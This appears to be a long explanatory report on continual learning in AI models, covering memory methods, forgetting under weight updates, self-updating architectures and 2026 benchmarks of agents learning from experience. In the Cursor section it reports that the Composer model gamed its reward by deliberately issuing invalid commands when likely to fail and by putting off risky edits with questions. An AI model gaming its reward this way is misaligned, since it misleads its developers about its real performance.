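The simplest way to make a model remember is to never clear its context window. For every token, a standard language model stores two lists of numbers in each of its layers, a key and a value. Together these form the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model compares the current position with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match. Because the cache keeps a separate record of every token, the model can look up an exact phrase from far back in the session.

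A long context takes a lot of memory, because the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, notes that a growing cache soon takes up more memory than all of the model's weights. Three years at 40,000 tokens a day comes to about 44 million tokens, or 44 times the length of a one-million-token window. If a model stored 100 kilobytes per token, the cache would take 4.4 terabytes. An eight-chip server of early 2025 had at most 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, while Nvidia's newer 72-chip GB200 NVL72 has about 14. Hardware is therefore approaching the point where one machine could hold a few years of one worker's experience, though dedicating a whole machine to this would be expensive.

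Long contexts have problems besides size. Models often make poor use of many connected details scattered across a long text. Each context also belongs to one session, so it offers no simple way to combine what thousands of copies have learned. Patel expects combining what copies learn to be the models' most important advantage over people.

Developers reduce the cost through *compaction*, the summarising that Patel criticised in Claude Code. The model writes the summary when the window is nearly full, so it has to guess what it will need later. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a refinement called Context-Folding, which trains the agent to manage its own window. The agent opens a separate branch for each subtask and replaces the intermediate steps with a short summary when the subtask is done. This can make the active context about a tenth as long.

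Another approach keeps the long text outside the context window. A recursive language model receives its input as a variable in a programming environment, where it can search the text, print parts of it, and call itself on individual chunks. A reader commenting on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of learning through context and notes, reports that this setup greatly improved results on long inputs without raising GPT-5's median cost, although runs took several times longer.

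### Written memories, skill files and Cartridges

An agent can keep what it learns after a session ends by writing notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a scheme in which an agent works on a task with everything it has found still in its context, then writes two kinds of text when it finishes. Memories are short notes that every later session will load, such as "this company prefers German". Documentation is a much longer account of what the agent did and learned. It stays on disk until a later session needs it, and one of the memories says where to find it.

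A skill file similarly stores instructions, and sometimes small programs, for one kind of work, and the agent opens it only when that work comes up. Agents can also write new tools for themselves or change the program that runs them. For example, a research agent called SICA edits its own code and keeps the changes that improve its test results.

Good notes are hard to write. The model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack, predict which parts will matter, and state them briefly in a form the copy will interpret correctly. Early memory features often saved irrelevant facts, which models then brought up in conversations where they did not belong.

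*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes to train this skill directly. After a model finishes a task and writes its notes, a new copy would receive the notes and attempt further tasks. The reward would depend on the performance of all the copies, minus a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the original, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model would also learn when to ignore its notes. The essay includes no experiment testing how well this would work. Its clear attraction is that developers could use the reinforcement learning methods they already have.

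A method from 2025 called Cartridges stores the model's internal activations instead of words. A model normally builds a KV cache that grows with the length of the documents it reads. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache that works nearly as well. To make one, the developer has the model generate practice conversations about the documents, then adjusts the numbers in the small cache until the model's predictions match the ones it makes with the full documents in view. The model's weights don't change. To answer a question about the documents, the system loads the Cartridge ahead of the question. For continual learning, the documents could be records of the agent's own past work. But nobody can read a Cartridge, so a manager can't find and correct a line in it as they could in a notes file.

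Businesses care a lot about being able to inspect and undo what a system has learned. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups whose core business is some form of learning from use. It finds that changes to memories and instructions are spreading first because they are cheap, they can be reversed, and a person can approve each one.

### Why weight updates cause forgetting

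A network with just two weights, *a* and *b*, can show why training on something new can spoil something old. Suppose its output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second, and it has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is zero, so only *a* affects the error, and training raises *a* to 3. The network now gives the right output for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

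The network could have stored both facts, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would satisfy them, but training on the new fact alone did not push *b* toward −1. If the developer mixes the old example in with the new one, a technique called replay, training finds the weights that fit both. Replay works well, but the developer has to keep the old data, or a substitute for it, and keep paying to train on it.

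Another technique makes important weights harder to change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar systems, describes a method that estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and adds a penalty for moving it:

loss = error on the new task + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

Here *θ*ᵢ* is the old value of a weight, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Both weights in the tiny network mattered equally for the old fact, so both importances can be set to 1. If *λ* is also 1 and the error is measured as half the squared error, training stops at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The old inputs then give 3 instead of 2, and the new ones give 2 instead of 3. The penalty has protected part of the old knowledge by keeping the network from fully learning the new fact.

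Developers can also limit how much of the network they train. In the most popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to a sticky note on a page of a cookbook. A typical grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, and a LoRA update of rank 16 adds two thin grids with about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Sparse memory finetuning instead uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that respond most strongly to the new material.

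In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how well current training methods work on a stream of new facts. They invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained them one after another into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They merged each update into the weights before training the next fact, so each new fact went into a model that all the previous ones had already changed. After twenty facts, they tested the first nineteen with new questions. Some required the model to repeat a fact, and others required it to use one, for example by working out whether a vessel made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen.

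| How each fact was trained | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Imitating answers that a copy with the fact in its prompt had written | 13% |
| Writing its own answers, with that copy's predictions as a guide | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences | 46% |

In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten more. How well it remembered the first fact depended much more on how the later facts were taught than on how the first one was. When the later facts were taught with repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When they were taught with varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. Keeping successive LoRA updates from overlapping made no clear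 difference.

A score of 46% after twenty facts is poor for a job, where a new employee may meet twenty unfamiliar facts on the first morning. When the researchers put the relevant fact in the original model's prompt, it scored 91%, though under more lenient marking. The experiments used models with four and eight billion weights, which are tiny by current standards, and most of the facts contradicted what the models had already learned.

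Sources disagree about whether larger models forget more or less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad initial training have made forgetting much milder. Developers train large models in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Wider networks also have more room to store new material without disturbing the old. Transformer, however, cites some evidence that larger language models may forget more. The success of staged training is only partly reassuring, because developers choose the mixture of data at every stage, whereas a system that learns on the job has to take its experience in the order it comes.

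Forgotten knowledge may also be easier to recover than test scores suggest. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts on which the model now failed every question. Training had made the model more likely to produce a statement of each fact, and typically 69% of that increase remained. The weights still held a trace of the fact, but the model could no longer use that trace to answer questions.

### Finding a signal to learn from

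Even if a method prevented all forgetting, developers would still need a way to decide what the model should learn. Suppose the owner of the building firm cancels a payment that the AI clerk had approved. The lesson might be that this supplier sends duplicates, that the firm was short of cash that week, or that the owner made a mistake. Training a model on everything that happens can teach it its own errors along with the lessons. Developers can use tests that pass or fail to train a model to write code, but most of what happens in an office isn't scored.

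Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, uses the behaviour of a very large number of users to train its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains the model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, tests the result to check that nothing important has got worse, and releases it. In a comparison with users, the share of Composer's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

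These gains are modest for such an enormous amount of data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the signal is noisy and that the method needs large batches. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. The company at first discarded examples with invalid commands, and Composer began to issue such commands deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided any loss of reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

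Cursor's method updates one model for all its users, so Composer learns what programmers in general accept, but not that one team dislikes a certain library. The company is exploring versions for individual organisations, but each would have far less data to learn from. Robotics has a similar method, called Learning While Deploying, in which a fleet of robots pools its experience to update one shared model. *Physical AI* notes that the developers have to check after every round that the robots can still do what they could before.

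*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures on mathematics problems. The model identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished answers it had finished from answers that ran out of space, and it edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. The edit required graded answers but no conventional training, so it took unusually little computation. However, it corrected a recurring fault in work the model could already do, which is easier than adding new knowledge.

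*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing new experience in written memory first, and training the weights only on patterns that later experience repeatedly confirms. When the weights gave wrong answers on new evidence, the agent would write out the outdated knowledge as text, correct it and train again. The proposal follows a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus stores events quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly through replay. The paper mostly describes algorithms that still need to be developed.

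### Architectures that update themselves

Some researchers want a model that changes part of itself as it reads, with no separate training run. The usual design gives the model a small internal memory that learns to predict one piece of information from another. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) writes the basic step as a regression problem. The memory is a grid of numbers *S*. Given a feature *x*ₜ of the text so far, it predicts the value *y*ₜ that comes next, and the error is

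*r*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁ᵀ*x*ₜ

The memory then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *η*ₜ*x*ₜ*r*ₜᵀ

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. In the simplest case, with single numbers and *x* = 1, if the memory predicts 2 and the right value is 5, the error is 3, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves the prediction to 3.5. A prediction of 5 would cause no change, so the memory stores mostly what it failed to predict. An added term can shrink old contents slightly at every step to make room for new ones. A version called Falcon-2 gives each column of the grid its own learning rate, so some parts of the memory can change faster than others.

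Titans, an architecture that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, uses a small neural network as its memory instead of the simple grid. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, surprising input causes a larger change in this network's weights, and old contents gradually decay. The rest of the model learns how to use the memory and what to store in it during the developer's main training run. The memory stays the same size however much the model reads, while a standard model's cache keeps growing, but the model has to compute weight updates while it is working.

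The same researchers later proposed *Nested Learning*, which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In a standard model, attention adapts to every token but retains nothing after the session, while the weights last across sessions but stay fixed during use. Their architecture, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at speeds in between, some after short stretches of text and others only after long ones. The slower blocks can retain information that the faster ones overwrite.

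In one test, a model had to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot much of the first language when it started the second. A version that updated at three different speeds retained nearly all of it. The result shows that forgetting can happen in the context window as well as in the weights.

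These tests were far smaller than the training of leading models, which uses tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens by Patel's figure. The largest experiment with Titans used a model of 760 million weights and 30 billion training tokens, and the largest with the full Hope architecture used 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. The researchers also put Hope's blocks into a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, already trained, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens.

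Whether such a model is a continual learner also depends on how its operator runs it. *Continual Learning Exam* classifies learning from the current input as *test-time training*, a way of computing updates that may or may not last. Titans carries what it learned into the next day's work if the operator saves the changed weights, but has only a more compact kind of context if its memory is reset after each conversation.

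### What separate weights cost

Saving changed weights for each customer would remove one of the main efficiencies of running large models. A chip spends much of its time moving weights out of memory. When a hundred customers use the same model, the chip can load the weights once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. If every customer has a different version, the chip has to load a different set for each. Full copies would also take more storage. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so copies for a thousand customers would need a thousand terabytes.

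Small updates reduce the problem. If each customer had a LoRA update one-hundredth the size of the model, the thousand customers would need ten terabytes plus one shared copy. The provider could also train on a firm's documents overnight, when employees aren't waiting for answers. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that large firms would pay for private versions, because a single senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. The economics are much worse for an ordinary chat user.

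Private weights also go out of date when the developer releases a better model. A customer can give the new model the old notes on the first day, but weight changes made for the old model generally will not work in the new one, so the provider has to repeat the training. Baseten concludes that continual learning requires specialisation, because remembering gets harder as the range of things to remember grows. The company has a commercial interest in specialised models, but its conclusion is consistent with the forgetting experiments, in which learning each new fact put the model at risk of forgetting earlier ones.

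Lack of trust may delay weight updates even where the price is acceptable. Gradient Flow argues that before letting a deployed model alter itself, a firm needs to know that nobody can poison the training data, that private information won't leak, and that engineers can trace and reverse a bad update. Gradient Flow expects these updates to begin in high-volume work with clear feedback, and Cursor's business fits that description well.

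### Whether context can replace weight updates

If notes and long contexts are enough for continual learning, companies can build it by making better use of methods they already have, without a new kind of learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that they are enough by distinguishing information from intelligence. An agent that answers the phone for a company needs to know the company's products, customers and habits, and this information fits in notes. The agent does not need to become more intelligent while it works, because developers release a more intelligent model every few months, and the new model can read the same notes.

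The essay estimates how long the notes would fit in the context window. It assumes a window of one million tokens, with half set aside for the task at hand. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, a new model with a larger window may be available to compress the old memories. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since few jobs produce thousands of words of essential new information every day. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

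People can hold only a handful of items in working memory, so they have to store almost everything they learn through lasting changes in the brain. A model can hold several books in its context at once, so it may need to store much less of what it learns in its weights.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain and AI safety, thinks this misunderstands what learning is for. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A 15-year-old with excellent notes is no substitute for the expert the same person would be after twenty years in a field. His standard examples of real continual learning are programs such as AlphaZero, which began with random weights and became an expert at board games by changing them over a very large number of games against itself.

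Byrnes's central argument is that a language model trained to imitate people can't imitate the process by which they learn over time. Suppose a model watches another program learn an Atari game over a million updates, from hopeless to expert, and learns to predict its moves at every stage. The developer then freezes the model's weights and asks it to continue as the program would. To do this faithfully, the model would have to reproduce in its temporary activations everything the program did by changing its weights a million times. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could find and run the same learning algorithm, but a real language model can only produce the closest imitation that its fixed structure allows. Similarly, he argues, a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process that changes Joe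 over that month.

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of real weight updates, but disputes how far this goes. He imagines a developer who trains a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not solve new problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A language model processes its context through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and he thinks this allows too few steps to learn a series of concepts that build on earlier ones. At the next token it has to start again with the same weights. A human student would understand the textbook a little better each week, because the student's brain would have changed.

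Commenters on the essay replied that the model does not start again from nothing, because it can write down a partial explanation and use it as input for the next step. A conclusion from the last layer can then pass back to the first. They added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit how it processes text. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that the model's notes only add more of the same. His critics thought he was too quick to rule out notes that the model had learned to write for itself. Nobody had run the experiment, so both sides were relying on intuitions about what a fixed set of layers can do.

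AI's success in mathematics does not settle the matter either. A proof of a famous problem can be extremely difficult and still combine concepts from the training data, which Byrnes thinks language models do very well. He explains their success at eight-hour programming tasks the same way. Someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new, while a person with ordinary experience would have to learn along the way.

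For most jobs, who is right depends on how much of what an employee learns is new in Byrnes's sense. The accounts clerk's exceptions are new facts in familiar terms, and a notes file can hold them. An unfamiliar scientific field is at the other extreme. Much office work lies between the two, and Byrnes expects models to struggle with private codebases whose many parts depend on each other in ways not described anywhere on the internet. The Manchu and Kalamang test gives him some support, since ordinary in-context learning failed to hold two new languages at once. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments support the other side for simple facts, because their model used these much more reliably from its prompt than from its weights.

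A system could also do both. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that existing pieces may be enough: a model writes notes, retrieves them when they are relevant, and later trains on them until it no longer needs them. Methods for the last step, known as context distillation, train a model to make the same predictions without a text as with it. One commenter pointed Byrnes to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana released in February 2026. It trains a second network to produce a LoRA update from a document almost instantly, without the usual training run. Byrnes did not think this was real continual learning, because it lacks the open-ended growth of his examples. He left open whether a loop that repeatedly retrained a model on its own experience could work. If it did, he wrote, the learning would come from the code that ran the retraining rather than from anything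 the model had picked up by imitating people.

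## How well AI agents now learn from experience

During 2026, several research groups gave agents series of related tasks and measured whether experience from the earlier tasks improved their work on the later ones. All the experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so they tested learning through context, notes and saved files.

### Why ordinary benchmarks can't show learning

An ordinary benchmark is a collection of separate problems, and the tester erases the agent's memory after each one. The scores therefore show how well the agent performs when it starts fresh, but not whether it would improve with experience.

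It isn't enough to run the problems in sequence without erasing anything. Scores might rise because the later problems happen to be easier, and a strong agent could score well throughout without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system on the same problems in two ways, once with its experience of the earlier problems and once with a reset before each problem. They call the difference in reward the *gain*:

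gain = reward with experience − reward without it

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they divide the average gain by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = average gain ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without experience)

The problems must also have something in common that is worth learning. Most benchmarks contain varied, independent problems, so an agent would gain little from remembering earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues instead built six long tasks containing 301 problems in total. Each task has hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by working on it. The agents fix bugs in two code libraries, query a database, estimate survival from a fictional disease, map radio transmitters, forecast furniture sales, and play poker against opponents with fixed habits.

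### A database that changes halfway

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. It isn't told how the database is organised, and the organisation is deliberately awkward. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero.

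Suppose an agent has to count the verified purchases in electronics. If it has already learned that the table "g2_reviews" holds the reviews and the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, it can answer after one query and score 0.93. An agent without this knowledge might need three queries and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database goes through a migration, as might happen when a firm changes its software. The migration adds a column of updated prices to the electronics table but leaves the old price column in place. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can still query the old column, and will get an outdated answer without any error message. The migration also renames other tables or removes some of their rows. The agent has to notice which of the facts it learned are out of date and keep using the rest.

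The best system on this task was Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average reward was 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without. It gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

Averaged over all six tasks, the normalised gains were lower:

| How the system kept its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
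| Coding agent that summarises long sessions (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | not tested | 8.6% |

The simplest method, keeping the whole history in context, produced the highest gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notes and for ACE, which cost more than three times as much to run as plain context with the same model. The evidence against Mem0 is weaker, because its gain with GPT-5.4 equaled that of plain context and both figures have wide margins of error.

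The figures and ranking have also shifted slightly since the paper. On the project's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 scores 24.1% both in plain context and in Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 is now ahead of plain context, at 22.4% to 18.9%. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, the newest of which uses a model from April, so it does not measure the models that companies use today.

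Gains varied widely between tasks. They were clearest in sales forecasting and radio mapping, where much of the benefit comes from keeping data that a reset agent never has. The forecaster sees one store's sales each year but has to predict demand at three, so it helps to have saved the other stores' records. The radio analyst has to remember transmitters that have gone silent. This learning is useful, but it is closer to record-keeping than to the taste that Patel's video editors developed.

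Agents gained much less from experience in coding, poker and the disease studies, and sometimes performed worse with it. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) when it started each hand with no memory of earlier ones, but 115 when it kept notes.

A large gain can also come from a very poor starting point. On the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with notes gained more than any other system, but its predictions were still worse than if it had given every group of patients the average survival rate in the current study. An employer would therefore need to know both the gain and the final performance.

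### Learning in professional work

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to those of a real job. The 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each task has five linked levels. In one task, a chip engineer compares an old processor design with the latest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, seeks approval from a security specialist, and writes a notice about faults in chips that customers have already bought. Findings from earlier levels are useful in later ones, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. It can keep its memories and skill files across all 120 tasks.

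The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that runs the model and manages its memory. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. In a second run, an agent that failed a level received feedback on the kind of mistake it had made and could revise its work once. Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. Across the 17 combinations, feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

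This design doesn't separate learning from prior ability. No agent did the same tasks with its memory reset before each one, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need this comparison to measure the value of retained knowledge. Opus 5 may have passed nearly half the levels because it learned from earlier work, or because it was already good at such tasks. The 5.3 points are also ambiguous, because an agent might do better on a second attempt even without feedback. They mostly reflect corrections to the current assignment, whereas learning on the job should also improve the next one.

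The fall in pass rates doesn't necessarily mean that agents fail to build on experience. With feedback, the median combination passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%, but an agent with a constant chance of passing each level would also complete five in a row much less often than one. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second levels it reached, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. These figures can't show whether experience helped, because later levels have more requirements and an agent reaches them only in tasks that have gone well so far.

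A strict pass mark makes the results harder still to interpret. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each one would pass only 44% of levels. Much of the shortfall could therefore be a reliability problem, caused by occasional mistakes.

Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, both general-purpose harnesses. A low score may therefore understate what a model could do in a better harness.

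### Faster work, but rarely better results

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their experience from earlier tasks with agents that were reset. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work), starting with easier tasks that should help with later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. Across three models and five fields, experience raised the score in 14 of the 15 combinations, counting only tasks where the agent gave valid answers both with and without it.

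In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also tested two of the models with their history and feedback but no skill files. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.469 when they were reset before every task, 0.585 with history and feedback alone, and 0.582 when skill files were added. Most of the benefit therefore came from having earlier work in context. Skill files tended to help when a task required an exact answer or a fixed procedure, while history and feedback alone usually worked better for open-ended answers.

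Some of the improvement may come from learning what the grader accepts. On healthcare questions with a single short answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 32% correct to 86%, with or without skill files. A gain this large could partly reflect learning the required format, but the experiment doesn't separate this from gains in medical knowledge. Learning formats has some value, since employees also have to learn their employer's, but it is much less than learning a profession.

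In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience makes agents better researchers. They gave agents series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. Each task was to build a predictive model or find an equation that fitted some data. One copy of the agent kept its session and files throughout a series, and another started each task afresh.

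All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions were on average 24 points better, on a 100-point scale, than those they found without it. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6's final results were clearly better, by 7.6 points, while the other four agents' changed by less than a point in either direction.

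Most of the advantage came from a quicker or better first solution. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, produced its first valid solution nine minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each run's first valid solution and counted only improvement on it, the experienced copies of every agent did worse. Experience gave the agents a head start but didn't make them better at improving their work afterwards. A firm might still value the time saved.

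Stronger models had less to gain, because they often reached good solutions without experience. The short time limit and small number of tasks gave agents little chance to develop expertise. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs. AgentCL, a related benchmark by Yiheng Shu, Yu Su and others, uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine what they learn from different tasks. Qin and colleagues cite it when they say that keeping experience doesn't necessarily help.

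### Recurring failures

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief about the database early on and keep acting on it, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a possible cause using 20 text games they designed with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. In another, the player combines ingredients to make gems. One agent tried a combination that failed, and its memory system summarized the failure as a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. With a complete record of the attempt, the agent could have reconsidered the evidence later.

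Complete records do not always work best, however. Kimi K3 did better with them than with four methods that condensed experience into lessons or procedures, but Opus 5 did slightly better with some of those methods. Both models did better still in OpenCode, a coding harness that let them decide when to consult earlier results or run a calculation.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to the latest feedback. In the sales task, one agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and cut its forecast to about 230 a year, with no growth. The next score was slightly lower, so it switched to growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 by 2040. It had several years of experience with these stores but let one result override that experience each time. Telling agents to trust their memories less would therefore worsen this problem while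 fixing the other.

Sometimes an agent remembers what worked but not why. Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout of some games between attempts while keeping the rules the same. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in the unchanged versions but by only 2.2 in the changed ones. Opus 5's improvement fell much less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the items had moved. Workers constantly have to apply what they've learned to altered situations, since a new client rarely resembles the last one in every detail.

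An agent can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In the disease task, each study records only some of the patients' characteristics, so an agent has to use earlier studies to fill the gaps. In the fifteenth study, one agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema". It gave all 28 the same estimate, although it had seen relevant data in earlier studies.

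That task gives agents no scores between studies, and it produced some of the smallest gains in *Continual Learning Bench*. The task is also difficult in other ways, but the small gains fit the earlier point that an agent needs some signal to learn from.

Many agents also stop looking for improvements once they have a method that partly works. In one run, Opus 5 failed several times to make more valuable gems, concluded that they were impossible, and repeated the recipes it already knew. In games that stayed the same between attempts, Li and colleagues scored the similarity of consecutive attempts at 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the best human players. After a worse result, these players set a new personal record on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

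### How agents compare with people

Between 21 and 30 college students played each of the 20 games, five or ten times depending on the game. The table compares them with some of the agents. Improvement is a player's average score in the last two or three attempts minus their average in the first two or three.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
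| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher peaks than any agent, but this comparison favours the students. The paper selected the best of more than 20 people separately for each game, while it averaged each agent's results over repeated trials. Even so, the leading agents had higher average scores than the selected students and improved at least as much. They also reached higher peaks than the average of the top five students, so they must have beaten the average student by a wider margin.

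Memory accounts for much of the agents' improvement. In a simpler harness, Opus 5's score rose by 11.4 points when it could read records of its earlier attempts and fell by 5.1 points when it couldn't. In short games with clear scores, the best current agents learn about as well as capable people, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can't learn from experience at all.

People still do better than agents in games that require a new strategy, while agents do better in games that depend on long sequences of actions or exact calculation. Effort may explain part of the difference. Some students stopped testing ideas in later attempts at a game that required patient investigation, whereas a paid employee might have kept going.

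Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning over a longer period. Models play an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, in which they can achieve up to 21 objectives. A single playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Each model has eight playthroughs to practise and take notes, and its score is the better of the next two. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the score of a copy that plays only twice.

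Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence of learning. Scores stayed flat across as many as 30 playthroughs, and practised copies did about as well as unpractised ones or worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one version of the board-game test, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

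Epoch AI also recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game. Thirteen finished, and the best achieved all 21 objectives. Leading models now sometimes score above the median person and occasionally match the best. However, a single discovery can greatly affect these scores. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best human player had used the same card, so finding it was a real achievement, but the perfect scores were little evidence of how well the model had learned the rest of the game.

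### A weak ability that is improving

These results suggest that AI agents can learn from experience, but only weakly and unevenly. Every experiment with a reset comparison found that experience helped at least some agents, and the best agents in the text games improved as much as strong human players. The clearest evidence of progress over time comes from the board game, where models went from no measurable learning to a gain of several objectives within months. Epoch AI attributes this to more capable models writing better notes. The improvement did not require a new way of updating weights, which supports Greenblatt's view that AI's weakness at learning is a matter of degree.

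Learning from experience hasn't improved in step with general ability, though. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the larger Opus 4.7 gained less from experience than Sonnet 4.6. In the text games, agents whose harness suited their model improved the most with experience. Switching OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its improvement from 14.5 to 22.2 points.

Current agents may also learn quickly at first and then stop. When Epoch AI gave models 18 playthroughs instead of 10, the extra practice made little difference, so it dropped the longer runs in September. But Patel's editors kept improving for months. If agents reach a limit after a few days of experience, they could score better on short tests without improving much in the ability that matters for jobs. Epoch AI's later results don't settle this, because it has not given the longer runs to the newer models, which learn better.

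The test conditions may have held the models back. Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. That is a fair test of a drop-in remote worker, but a firm that wanted useful work from an agent could build reminders to reorganise its notes into the harness.

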